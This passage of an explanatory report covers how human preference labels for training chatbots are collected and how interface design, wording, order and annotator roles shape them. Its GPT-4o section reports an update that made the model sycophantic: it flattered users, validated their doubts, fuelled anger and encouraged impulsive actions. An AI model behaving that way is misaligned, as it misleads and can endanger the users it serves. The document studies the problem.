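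Anthropic's workers marked how strongly they preferred one reply over another. The guidance told them to press a button near the middle if the two were equally good or both had serious problems. The researchers then dropped every pair with the weakest level of preference and gave the rest equal weight as wins and losses. A worker could therefore keep a bad pair out of the training data, but her answer did not distinguish two bad replies from two good ones.

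Meta made more use of the strength of preference. Annotators had to choose a reply and then say whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". Touvron and colleagues added this to the usual loss as a margin, m:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

The margin is larger when the annotator reports a stronger preference. Suppose the reward model scores the chosen reply 1 point above the other. The loss is 0.31 without a margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1. With that margin, the gap has to reach 2 points for the loss to fall back to 0.31. Touvron and colleagues found that the margin made their helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs of clearly different replies.

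The margin also changes how the labels of people who disagree add up. Imagine that everyone who chooses A on the tablets pair calls it negligibly better, while everyone who chooses B has noticed the danger and calls it significantly better. With illustrative margins of 0 and 2, the lowest average loss comes at these gaps:

| Share choosing A | r(A) − r(B) without margins | r(A) − r(B) with margins |
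|---|---|---|
| 70% | +0.85 | +0.43 |
| 60% | +0.41 | −0.27 |

In the second row B wins, although most annotators chose A. This result is good if strong preferences come from knowing more, but bad if some annotators just use strong words more freely. Touvron and colleagues justify the margin by its effect on accuracy, which does not settle whose preferences should count for more.

On Meta's helpfulness test data, the reward model predicted the annotator's choice for 81% of the pairs marked "significantly better" but only 55% of those marked "negligibly better / unsure", close to the 50% expected from guessing. Annotators may also choose that last label for two different reasons: they are confident that the replies are equally good, or they have no idea which is better.

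### How the annotators' role changes the standard

Whether these practices are good ones depends partly on which of Coyne's three roles the annotators play. The table applies the roles to the tablets pair, with separate rows for evidence about facts and evidence about a community's views, because the two call for different designs:

| Role | A suitable question | A valid check | A fair way to combine labels |
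|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the developers' judgement | Which reply best fits our policy on medical advice? | Agreement with the developers' own labels | Pick one winner and treat disagreement as error |
| Evidence about facts | Given what you know, which reply is medically sound? | Agreement among people with relevant knowledge | Majority vote |
| Evidence about a community's views | Which reply would most patients find acceptable? | Whether the annotators represent the community | Keep the percentages |
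| Authority | As a representative of the public, how should a chatbot answer this? | Whether selection was random and representative | Majority vote as a starting point, with a moral argument for it |

Agreement between annotators is a sensible check when there is one right answer, but it makes little sense when the annotators represent a public that disagrees, because high agreement may then mean that the project recruited too narrow a group.

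The case for majority voting on facts comes from Condorcet's jury theorem. If people judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. But when each person is more likely to be wrong, adding people makes the majority less reliable. For example, if 70% of a pool of annotators do not know that stopping tablets suddenly can be dangerous, hiring more people from that pool makes a mistaken majority almost certain.

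Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension, and Anthropic's and DeepMind's projects as evidence. InstructGPT fits well, since its researchers screened annotators for agreement with the researchers' own judgements. Anthropic's project is harder to place because, as Coyne points out, its researchers discussed hard cases with workers on Slack, which mixed their own judgement into the evidence. The expanded instructions did this more directly, by telling workers which replies were good. DeepMind's Sparrow also looks like a mixture. Whether a reply contains financial advice is a factual matter, but DeepMind decided that the chatbot should not give any.

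Annotators can reasonably combine extension and evidence. For example, if a developer wants its model to follow medical facts, annotators extend the developer's wishes by supplying evidence about medicine. But Coyne argues that extension and authority cannot be combined, because a company that removes annotators for disagreeing with it destroys the independence that gave them authority. The danger is that a company could shape the labels through its own instructions and screening, then present them as the public's decision. If the model then caused harm, the annotators would seem partly responsible.

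Coyne also criticises instructions that leave the annotator's role unclear. When OpenAI told annotators to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", they could have applied company policy, their own views or those of the community. Coyne suggests that this confusion may partly explain why annotators often disagree. This is plausible but untested. A project could test it by randomly assigning annotators to the different questions in the table.

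### Splitting the judgement into dimensions

Coyne mainly recommends dividing annotation into separate dimensions and choosing a role for each. He would treat the accuracy of advice about a medicine's dosage as a question of fact, the offensiveness of a song lyric as a question about community standards, and a chatbot's tone as largely the developer's choice. Representatives of the public would decide whether a chatbot should take a position on a political controversy. For the tablets pair, clinicians would judge how dangerous the missing warning is, and the developer would decide how warm the reply should be.

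Tests of the chatbot Sparrow provide some evidence that raters agree more about harm when they judge specific rules than when they judge one general rule. Glaese and colleagues had annotators hold 1,078 conversations with an early version of the chatbot. In about half, the annotators tried to make it break one specific rule, and in the rest, a general rule against harmful statements. Other raters then judged the conversations against all the rules. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.53 when the researchers combined the answers about specific harms, compared with 0.37 for the general rule.

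Specific rules also directed annotators' attention. Annotators with the general rule seldom tried to get financial advice out of the chatbot, even though their instructions listed it as an example of harm. So a criterion may influence annotators less as part of a long set of instructions than as the only question they have to answer. The result doesn't show that specific questions produce more accurate labels, because two people can agree on a wrong answer. At least 19 of the conversations that used the general rule also revealed harms that no specific rule covered, which is a good reason to keep one open question alongside the specific ones.

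Meta gave annotators separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety, and trained a reward model for each. On the helpfulness test data, the helpfulness model predicted 63% of annotators' choices and the safety model 56%. On the safety data, the safety model led only narrowly, by 64.5% to 62.8%. The two sets of labels evidently differed, but both models were specialised, so the comparison doesn't measure how much Meta gained over using a single model for both.

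Combining the dimensions is harder. Once clinicians have judged the danger and the developer has settled the tone, somebody must decide how much warmth can make up for a missing warning. Coyne leaves this open, replying that a single overall label also contains a weighting, although a hidden one. That is true, but an annotator gives an overall label after seeing both answers, whereas a developer who fixes the weights in advance does so without seeing them. Weights that work for most health questions might let a very kind reply outweigh a dangerous omission. OpenAI's exception for high-stakes subjects helps protect against this. Developers can also ask annotators for an overall choice after the separate judgements, and investigate the pairs where that choice conflicts with the weighted total.

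### GPT-4o and one-click feedback

Ratings from users are very different from ratings by annotators. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One of them used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users as an additional reward signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company added that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.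 *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company as saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Users who see a thumbs-up button get no criteria for judging a reply and no second reply to compare it with. The man who asked about his tablets could sincerely approve of answer A because he would see nothing on his screen about what it left out. His click helps predict what users will like, but it is poor evidence of what he would want if he knew the danger.

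OpenAI's checks before release had a similar weakness. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The company's other tests generally looked good, but none of the tests behind its release decisions measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the version anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Asking more users the same question might only have made the company more confident about the release.

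### Where human comparisons enter training now

The same account describes how OpenAI trained the models in ChatGPT in 2025. After the usual fine-tuning on example answers, some of them written by existing models, OpenAI used reinforcement learning with rewards from a variety of sources. The rewards took into account whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether users liked them, and whether they followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. OpenAI does not explain what its primary reward signal consisted of, so it is unclear how much of it came from paid annotators. In testing before a release, small groups of users compared replies side by side.

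Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) had already divided the work between people and AI. Human comparisons trained the initial model to be helpful. For harmlessness, a language model judged outputs against a written list of principles, the constitution. Coyne regards the choice of principles as an extension of the developers' judgement, and the model's application of them as a kind of evidence drawn from its training text. In a variation called Collective Constitutional AI, a group from outside the company chooses the principles.

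A constitution still has the problem of wording, because its principles serve much the same purpose as an annotator's instructions. The problem is easier to study, though, since a developer can reword a principle and have the model judge thousands of pairs again at little cost. Automatic checks avoid the problem for mathematics and code, but not for matters such as tone.

In 2026, Coyne still calls RLHF the dominant way to align language models with human preferences, but he does not say how much of a frontier model's training signal comes from human labels. At most, this evidence supports the conclusion that human comparisons remain one of several inputs and that their share is unknown.

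### What the papers leave out

The instructions that Ouyang and colleagues print are excerpts from the final evaluation. Their priorities are the reverse of those in training, when annotators put helpfulness first. The training instructions and some of the questions on the form also changed during the project, and the researchers answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Anthropic's researchers gave guidance on Slack every day, and their appendix reproduces one message. These conversations were part of the guidance annotators received, so copying only the printed instructions would not replicate the original study.

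A paper may leave out work that a laboratory did. For example, the laboratory may have tested several wordings and recorded which one each annotator saw, but kept the results private because they were commercially valuable. Coyne's complaint that developers give partial reasons for their choices therefore applies to what they have published, and may be an unfair criticism of what they did.

A written instruction does not prove that annotators followed it. Anthropic's expanded guidance warned workers that the assistant often made up websites and said they should view any link with great suspicion. The researchers report that workers still often preferred replies with broken links.

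## Randomised experiments on screen layout, order and response format

Researchers can measure how much a screen's design changes labels by randomly assigning annotators to different screens and having them judge the same items. They have done this most thoroughly with hate speech, where annotators only decide whether a label fits one short text. This makes the effect of the screen easier to isolate than it would be if annotators were comparing two long chatbot replies.

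### Five layouts for the same tweets

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, recruited 917 annotators in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. After a tutorial with definitions and examples, each annotator judged whether up to 50 tweets from a set of 3,000 contained hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. The researchers randomly assigned annotators to one of five layouts, and three people labelled each tweet in each layout.

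| Layout | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| A: both labels on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| B: hate speech on one screen, offensive language on the next | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| C: as B, in the opposite order | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| D: hate speech for all the tweets, then offensive language for all of them | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| E: as D, in the opposite order | 31.8% | 59.0% |

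Annotators who saw both labels on one screen used each label less often than annotators given any other layout. Kern and colleagues suggest two explanations. The hate speech button came first, so some annotators may have satisficed by clicking it and moving on without considering the second label. Alternatively, seeing the labels side by side may have led annotators to distinguish too sharply between them. The researchers say they should have included a sixth layout with the buttons reversed, which would have shown how much the order mattered.

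In layouts D and E, annotators went through the same tweets twice, and they applied each label less often when it came second. The researchers suspect fatigue but did not test for it.

Annotators label more tweets as hate speech when the questions are separate, but this does not necessarily mean the labels are better. Survey researchers generally prefer a series of yes-or-no questions to a "select all that apply" list because it makes respondents think about each option. However, Eckman and colleagues note that yes-or-no questions can also encourage people to say yes regardless of the content. Without a correct answer for each tweet, the higher rates could reflect either more careful reading or a tendency to say yes.

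Labels for individual tweets also differed between layouts. When Kern and colleagues compared the majority labels from each pair of layouts, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech and from 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language. Some of this disagreement would have occurred on identical screens, because different people did the labelling, but Kern and colleagues didn't run any layout twice, so the amount is unknown. The differences in overall rates are more reliable because each rate comes from about 9,000 labels.

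### The effect on trained classifiers

The researchers then trained a separate classifier on the labels from each layout. They used BERT, a small language model with about 110 million parameters, and repeated the training ten times. They tested each classifier on new tweets with labels from all five layouts.

For offensive language, the one-screen layout (layout A) did worst. Its classifier had a balanced accuracy of 77.2%, compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the others. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on tweets with and without the label.) For hate speech, layout A came fourth at 69.0%, ahead of layout C at 68.1%. A second measure was the chance that a classifier scores a random hateful tweet above a random non-hateful one. Layout A came first on this measure, at 80.6% compared with 79.4% to 80.3% for the others. Kern and colleagues conclude that no layout was clearly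 the best.

These scores measure how well a classifier predicts annotators, so a low score does not necessarily mean it learned something false. Classifiers did not generally do better on test labels from their own layout, so the classifier from layout A was probably not at a disadvantage even though four-fifths of the test labels came from other layouts. The layout that produced the test labels mattered more than whether it matched the training layout. Classifiers for offensive language scored below average on test labels from layout A, while classifiers for hate speech scored highest on them. A developer who switched to a new screen for both training and testing could therefore see accuracy rise only because the new labels were easier to predict. Reward models have the same problem when developers test them on held-out labels from the same instrument.

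### The order of questions and items

*Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier experiment that also varied the order of the questions. According to the researchers' slides, *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022), 1,007 annotators labelled the same 20 tweets. Some chose between hate speech, offensive language and neither on one screen. Others answered up to two yes-or-no questions. If the hate speech question came first, annotators saw the offensive language question only after answering no. If the offensive language question came first, they saw the hate speech question only after answering yes.

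| Task | Hate speech | Offensive language only | Remainder, nearly all "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | 41.3% | 40.0% | 18.7% |
| Hate speech question first | 46.6% | 35.4% | 18.0% |
| Offensive language question first | 39.3% | 33.8% | 26.9% |

In the two-question versions, annotators could skip the second question by answering yes to hate speech in one version or no to offensive language in the other. Both answers were unusually common. This fits motivated misreporting, in which survey respondents learn which answers trigger more questions and avoid them. The experiment did not test this explanation, but a later one, reported in *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), found something similar. Annotators asked to flag mistakes in suggested labels made fewer corrections when they also had to supply the right value. A preference screen that requires a written explanation only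 when annotators reject both answers could discourage them from rejecting both.

The tweets annotators had already seen also affected their labels. They labelled moderately hateful tweets as hate speech 51% of the time after milder tweets, but only 33% after more hateful ones. Psychologists call this a contrast effect. The researchers describe the evidence as preliminary, but the gap of 18 percentage points is larger than any difference between layouts in either experiment. Similarly, an annotator who has just read a reply recommending a dangerous overdose might consider answer A's missing warning about blood pressure tablets a minor fault.

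Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found that labels in three datasets depended on the preceding item. A low-quality item could raise the next rating, as a contrast effect would, or lower it.

A 2024 study by Beck and colleagues found that annotators gradually became slightly less likely to label tweets hateful or offensive over the course of the task. Beck suggests that fatigue or learning may have caused this. If annotators were getting tired, their early labels are better, but if they were learning to apply the definitions, their later labels are. The study could not distinguish between these explanations. One way to do so would be to give the same items, with known answers, to some annotators early and to others late.

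Beck recommends showing items in random order. This prevents one sequence from affecting every annotator in the same way, but each label still depends partly on the items before it. Random ordering also conflicts with active learning, where an algorithm picks the next item that would teach the model most. A preference project that shows annotators a long run of difficult pairs might save money on labels but change how annotators judge the pairs.

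### Ratings compared with rankings

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected two kinds of judgement on the same answers from a small language model. In one format, people rated each answer separately from 1 to 7. In the other, they saw two answers and picked the better one or marked them as equal. The researchers then checked whether the higher-rated answer was also the one people chose.

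The two formats disagreed on 59.4% of the 500 pairs that people judged. But in most of these cases, one format produced a tie and the other a winner:

| Result for people | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats, or a tie in both | 40.6% |
| A tie in one format and a winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

When both formats produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time. GPT-3.5, which judged many more pairs, had a similar overall rate of disagreement between formats (58%), but its winners were opposite on only 9% of pairs.

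The response format may not be the main reason people's ratings and choices disagree. Bansal and colleagues also compared one person's choices with the majority choice of three others, all in the pairwise format. They gave half credit when only one side had marked a tie, and found agreement of 62.7%. Under the same scoring rule, ratings and choices agree about 63% of the time. The two comparisons differ somewhat, but they suggest that changing the format may cause little more disagreement than changing the annotator. Separating the effects of format and annotator would require having the same people repeat each format, or randomly assigning large groups to the formats.

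Annotators' explanations suggest that the format still had some effect. In one example, annotators who compared two answers chose the dense one because the other seemed dull, while annotators who rated the answers separately marked the dense one down. This resembles the preference reversals in the Las Vegas experiment.

Bansal and colleagues tested how the response format affects a model by training one reward model on ratings and another on choices. The language model generated 64 answers to each request, and each reward model selected one. Human judges then compared the selected answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Answers selected by the reward model trained on ratings won 39.2% of the time, and those selected by the one trained on choices won 45.1%, compared with 33.9% for answers selected at random.

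The seemingly clear advantage of training on choices disappeared when the judges rated answers separately. The model trained on ratings then improved by 5 points and the one trained on choices by 4.3. A developer who trains and evaluates with the same format may therefore overestimate that format's benefits. The training labels also came from GPT-3.5, with almost twice as many comparisons as ratings, so this part of the study can't show what happens when people's labels change format.

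Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, matched the data more closely and found smaller differences. Human annotators rated two answers from 1 to 5 on several attributes, then chose one and said how strongly they preferred it. The researchers trained reward models on each kind of label and tested them on RewardBench, a set of pairs with a designated better answer. The model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0%, and the one trained on choices with the usual Bradley-Terry loss scored 91.5%. Multiplying the loss by the strength of preference, so that "much better" counted three times as much as "slightly better", raised the choice model's score to 92.7%. Training the ratings model further on these weighted choices raised its score to 93.7%.

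The ratings and choices in this dataset had a correlation of 0.90. However, annotators rated first and may have tried to make their choices consistent with their ratings. Wang and colleagues did not randomly assign people to one format, so the result shows that the two kinds of label can work well together, but not what either would have looked like if collected alone.

For AI judges, a more recent comparison favours scoring each response separately. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested whether irrelevant features that a judge likes could change its verdict. These features reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences, compared with 9% of absolute scores. The result may not apply to human annotators.

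### The position of an answer

If annotators favour one side of the screen, a model whose answers always appear there gains an unfair advantage. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators preferred the second answer on 41.6% of pairs and the first on 36.5%. But Wang and colleagues could not tell whether position bias caused the difference, because stronger models may have written more of the second answers.

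*PRISM-X* (2026) randomised the positions of four answers, so each position would be ranked best about 25% of the time if position had no effect. People ranked the last answer best 28.6% of the time, and each of the other three between 23.2% and 24.1%. Being last multiplied an answer's odds of being chosen by 1.19. If the effect were the same with two equally good answers, choices would split roughly 54% to 46% instead of evenly.

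AI models simulating the users had a stronger bias in the opposite direction, ranking the first answer best 33.8% of the time and the last 15.0%. Developers who replace some annotators with AI models should not assume that the position bias stays the same. Randomising positions takes almost no effort and keeps the bias from favouring any one model. It doesn't correct individual labels, so recording where each answer appeared is still worthwhile.

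### Ties, uncertainty and sliders

Wang and colleagues left out an "equally good" button so that annotators would look for small differences. In 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one answer. A tie on a five-point scale may therefore mean only that the scale is too coarse to show the difference.

Forcing a choice did not get rid of close calls, though. The researchers excluded 22% of the pairs from training because the annotators' preferences averaged out to roughly zero. For example, if two people thought the first answer slightly better and a third thought the second slightly better, the average rounded to zero. A tie button would have let annotators report close calls directly, and the researchers could have told apart people who saw no difference and people who disagreed.

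*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) examined public comparison sites, where users pick the better of two models' answers or call a draw. It found that draws depended more on how difficult or subjective the question was than on how close the models' ratings were. Rating systems usually treat a draw as evidence that the models are equally capable, but they predicted later results 1% to 3% better, in relative terms, when they did not update ratings after draws. The gain was small but held in four rating systems and three datasets.

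A "don't know" button can also help identify items that are hard to judge. Few annotators used it in the 2022 hate speech experiment, and Beck considers its value unclear. But Eckman and colleagues describe another study in which labellers marked their judgements as uncertain more often for some kinds of text, and the trained model also struggled with those texts. For preference labels, separate buttons for "equally good", "equally bad" and "I can't judge this" seem better than a single "tie" button, because each answer calls for a different response. For example, a developer could send the pairs that people can't judge to an expert.

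Sliders let annotators express finer degrees of preference, but the evidence that they help is weak. Du (2025), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, randomly divided 15 annotators into three groups. One group made a simple choice between answers, another used a five-point scale, and the third used separate sliders to rate how much they supported and opposed each answer. Preference models trained on the three sets of labels had accuracies of 74.2%, 75.8% and 78.9% respectively. Agreement between annotators was also higher with sliders (0.79) than with simple choices (0.67).

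With five people in each group, one or two unusually careful annotators could have produced these differences. The agreement scores are also hard to compare, because the slider measure counts close answers as partial agreement, while the simple-choice measure counts only exact matches. Du's idea of separating support from opposition is still interesting because it would let an annotator record that she likes answer A's warmth but strongly objects to its lack of a warning, which a single slider between A and B would hide.

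### Choosing which answers to compare

Annotators can only choose between the answers they see. Suppose that a reward model's score is a weighted sum of two attributes, warmth and safety. The difference between two answers is then:

r(A) − r(B) = w₁ × (difference in warmth) + w₂ × (difference in safety)

If both answers leave out the warning about stopping tablets, they don't differ in safety, so the second term is zero whatever the value of w₂. Choices between these two answers therefore give no information about how much annotators care about safety.

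In a Meta study, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in all. Participants chose between answers that the researchers had selected to reflect different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models, whose answers in English matched only 41% of people's preferences. When they sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional values.

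The researchers addressed this by having one model write all four answers together, instructing it to make them represent diverse values. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%. To test the effect on training, they kept the requests the same but varied the source of the answers. An AI judge chose the answers that best fitted a particular value, and the researchers trained models on its choices. With ordinary answers, even from 21 different models, the trained models beat the originals only about half the time, as they would by chance. They won around 70% to 90% of comparisons when trained with the deliberately varied answers.

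The same AI judge labelled all the datasets, so this is strong evidence that the choice of answers affects what a model can learn. It is not direct evidence about human labels, and the judge also evaluated the finished models. Meta then used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 human comparisons from 3,603 annotators. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators saw three deliberately varied answers and one ordinary answer.

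Deliberately varying the answers also gives the designer more influence. An instruction to represent diverse values does not specify which values appear, and a model may exaggerate views it rarely expresses. Wide variation helps people consider what matters to them, which is useful for design, but it may make the data less suitable for prediction by leading people to judge contrasts that users would never see. Including an ordinary answer, as Zhang and colleagues did, helps keep the comparison realistic.

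### A direct test for reward models

The best randomised experiments on layout used tweet labels to train small classifiers, so any similar effect on reward models is an inference. There is good reason to expect some effect. Kern and colleagues cite survey research showing that opinion questions are more sensitive to wording and order than factual ones, and choosing between two chatbot replies is often a matter of opinion.

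But some of these effects may cancel out when annotators compare two answers. An annotator who becomes stricter during a session about what counts as hateful will label fewer tweets as hateful. If she becomes equally strict about both answers in a pair, her choice between them stays the same. Effects that change the weight of one attribute are the most likely to remain. For example, a layout might make an answer's warmth easier to notice than a missing warning. Experiments on tweets can't measure how common these effects are.

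A direct test would randomly assign annotators to interfaces and give every group the same pairs of answers. One group might have to choose one answer from each pair, while a second could also declare a tie. A third would repeat the forced choice to measure how much people disagree when they use the same interface. Within each group, software would randomise the order of the pairs and the position of each answer. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) used a similar design for image editing and other tasks, assigning each person one of six interfaces, including buttons, sliders and rankings with or without ties. Another experiment could keep the screen fixed and randomise how the answers were generated.

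The researchers would then train a separate copy of the same reward model on each group's labels, using an equal number of labels per group, and test each copy on new labels from every group. They would repeat this training and testing several times. They would also need a measure that doesn't depend on any of the formats. For medical questions, for example, clinicians could check whether the answers each reward model selects contain dangerous omissions.

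An experiment needs about 1,560 independent labels per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 50% to 55% in how often annotators choose the reply with a safety warning, at the usual 5% significance level. The real number would be higher because labels from the same person are not independent. Training the reward models would take more data, but Wang and colleagues needed fewer than 7,000 pairs. Collecting three labels for each of 7,000 pairs in three groups would take 63,000 labels. At a dollar per label, Lambert's lowest estimate, that is $63,000, about an eighth of the price he gives for a small data contract.

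## Experiments on question wording, instructions and annotator training

An annotation screen can change labels unintentionally, but developers also change them on purpose, by telling annotators what to look for or training them to judge in a particular way. Developers can infer what people value from their choices only if they correctly assume how people turn values into choices. When that assumption is wrong, researchers usually look for a better one. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead kept the assumption and tested how far they could make people's choices fit it.

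### Partial return and regret

The experiments used a game in which a vehicle drives around a grid. Each move subtracts one point, a coin adds one point and reaching the destination adds 50. Participants compared two short paths, usually of three moves each, and chose one.

There are at least two sensible ways to judge an unfinished journey. Partial return counts the points the vehicle has earned so far. Regret counts the points it has thrown away compared with the best possible journey from the same starting square:

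partial return = points earned on the path

regret = best total possible from the start − (points earned on the path + best total still possible from its end)

In one of the paper's examples, one path earns more points but the other shows better driving. Suppose, for illustration, that the destination is five moves from the start. The best possible total is then 50 − 5 = 45.

| Path | Partial return | Moves still needed | Best final total | Regret |
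|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour: three moves away from the destination, ending on a coin | −3 + 1 = −2 | 8 | −2 + 42 = 40 | 5 |
| Direct: three moves towards the destination | −3 | 2 | −3 + 48 = 45 | 0 |

The detour has the higher partial return, but the direct path has the lower regret. If the Bradley-Terry formula uses partial return as the score, it predicts that 73% of people will choose the detour. If it uses regret, it predicts that 99% will choose the direct path.

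Most researchers, including Christiano and colleagues, have assumed partial return. If people judge by regret instead, this assumption can distort the learned reward. Suppose everyone chooses the direct path. A developer who assumes partial return has to conclude that the direct path earned more points in its three moves, which is possible only if the coin has a negative value, and a vehicle trained on that reward would avoid coins.

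### Showing the numbers, training people and changing the question

The researchers taught all participants the rules and point values, so they could check every choice against a known reward. They then ran three experiments, randomly assigning participants to groups in each.

In the first experiment, participants saw each path's partial return or regret, but nobody told them to use it. In the second, participants learned to calculate one of these quantities. They practised on 18 pairs, 12 of them with feedback, before labelling 50 new ones. In the third, only the question changed. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Another group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", meant to encourage judgement by partial return. A final group answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", meant to encourage judgement by regret.

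The table gives the share of choices that matched the target, which was the path with the higher partial return or the lower regret. It includes a follow-up in which participants trained on one game and then labelled paths from another.

| Change | Target | People (changed group / control) | Match in control group | Match in changed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
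| Numbers on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Question only | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Question only | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

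Displaying the numbers had a large effect, but a real project couldn't do it because the software would need access to the reward that the labels are supposed to reveal. Training had a similar effect in the same game. However, the trained groups were asked questions such as "which path has the highest score so far?", while the control group was asked a different question, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the training from the effect of the question.

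Changing only the question moved choices towards partial return by about ten percentage points and had no detectable effect on regret. The researchers chose the wordings by voting among themselves, so other wordings might work better. In another follow-up, they added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place and asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted people to consider where the vehicle ended up, including its luck. Although they were specialists, they misjudged the question's effect, and it moved choices significantly towards regret, which measures the quality of the decision regardless of luck.

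The follow-up with a new game is the most relevant to annotation projects, which also train people on a few examples and then give them different material. Participants learned to judge the paths of a delivery van, then labelled the paths of a spaceship with different point values. Those who had learned partial return kept using it, but those who had learned regret chose much as the control group did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since regret is harder to calculate. On a seven-point scale of difficulty staying focused, the regret group averaged 2.4 and the partial return group 1.2. The control group also already matched regret on 73% of choices, which left less room for training to increase the match.

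The samples are small, and the significance tests count labels rather than people. With ten people in a group, one or two unusual participants could account for much of a difference. The researchers also excluded many people who misunderstood the game, including 33 of the 60 in the question experiment. In the training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from both the control group and the partial return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. Learning to calculate regret may also have taught people the game, and the remaining groups were no longer strictly comparable.

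### Better-fitting labels and the learned reward

The researchers then learned a reward function from each set of labels and checked how often a vehicle following it played almost perfectly. In most cases, this happened more often with labels from the groups whose conditions had been changed than with labels from the control group.

Training people to use partial return in the original game was the clearest exception. Their choices fitted the assumed formula well, but the learned reward often led to poor driving. The likely cause was that most pairs compared paths of equal length. Adding a bonus to every move raises both partial returns in such a pair by the same amount, so the labels couldn't show whether the vehicle should finish its journey or drive around forever collecting the bonus. Results improved when the researchers added 50 artificial labels for pairs in which one path reached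 the destination early. Even when annotators follow the assumed rule, their labels can lack information the developer needs if they aren't asked about the right pairs.

The learned reward also seemed to improve in the regret group that moved to the spaceship game and the one that only saw a new question, although choices in both groups had barely changed. Better-fitting labels do not easily explain this. The researchers judged the improvement by comparing curves, without a significance test, so it may be due to chance.

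### From paths to chatbot replies

Partial return and regret can disagree only when the task continues after the part that people judge. When annotators compare two complete answers to the same request, developers usually treat each answer as the end of the task. Both answers then have the same starting point and a best possible future return of zero, so the one with the higher partial return always has the lower regret. Training annotators to use one rule instead of the other would therefore not change which answer they choose.

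The difference between judging outcomes and judging decisions reappears in longer conversations. Suppose a third reply to the man with the blood pressure tablets only asks which medicine he takes. An annotator who judges immediate outcomes would probably prefer answer B, the curt reply with the warning, because the question gives him no advice. An annotator who judges decision-making might prefer the question, because the danger of stopping the tablets depends on the medicine. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their approach to be most useful for training language models on longer tasks of this kind.

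They did not test it on text, though. Their experiments were so informative because they could tell participants that a coin was worth one point, whereas researchers have no known value for how much an annotator cares about kindness in a medical reply.

### Knowing that the answers will train an AI

Annotators usually know that their labels will train a model, and this knowledge can affect their choices. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) studied this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the second player accepts or rejects the proposal. Rejection leaves both with nothing, so a second player who only wants money should accept any offer above zero.

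In five experiments, researchers told some participants that their responses would train an AI to make proposals. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU, the researchers' university. The participants who were told about the training held out for fairer splits even when this cost them money, whether or not they could benefit from the AI's training. They continued to do so in a later session, after learning that their answers would no longer train an AI.

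In Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, some participants trained an AI that would respond to offers, including offers they might make in a later session. A calculating participant would have accepted unfair offers, both to earn money immediately and to teach the AI to accept unfair offers later, but participants rejected them. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people training an AI relied more on intuition than on deliberation.

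It isn't clear why people behave like this because the 2024 study did not ask participants about their motives, as Kool points out in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. They may have wanted to make the AI fairer, or the setting may have brought out their usual dislike of unfair offers.

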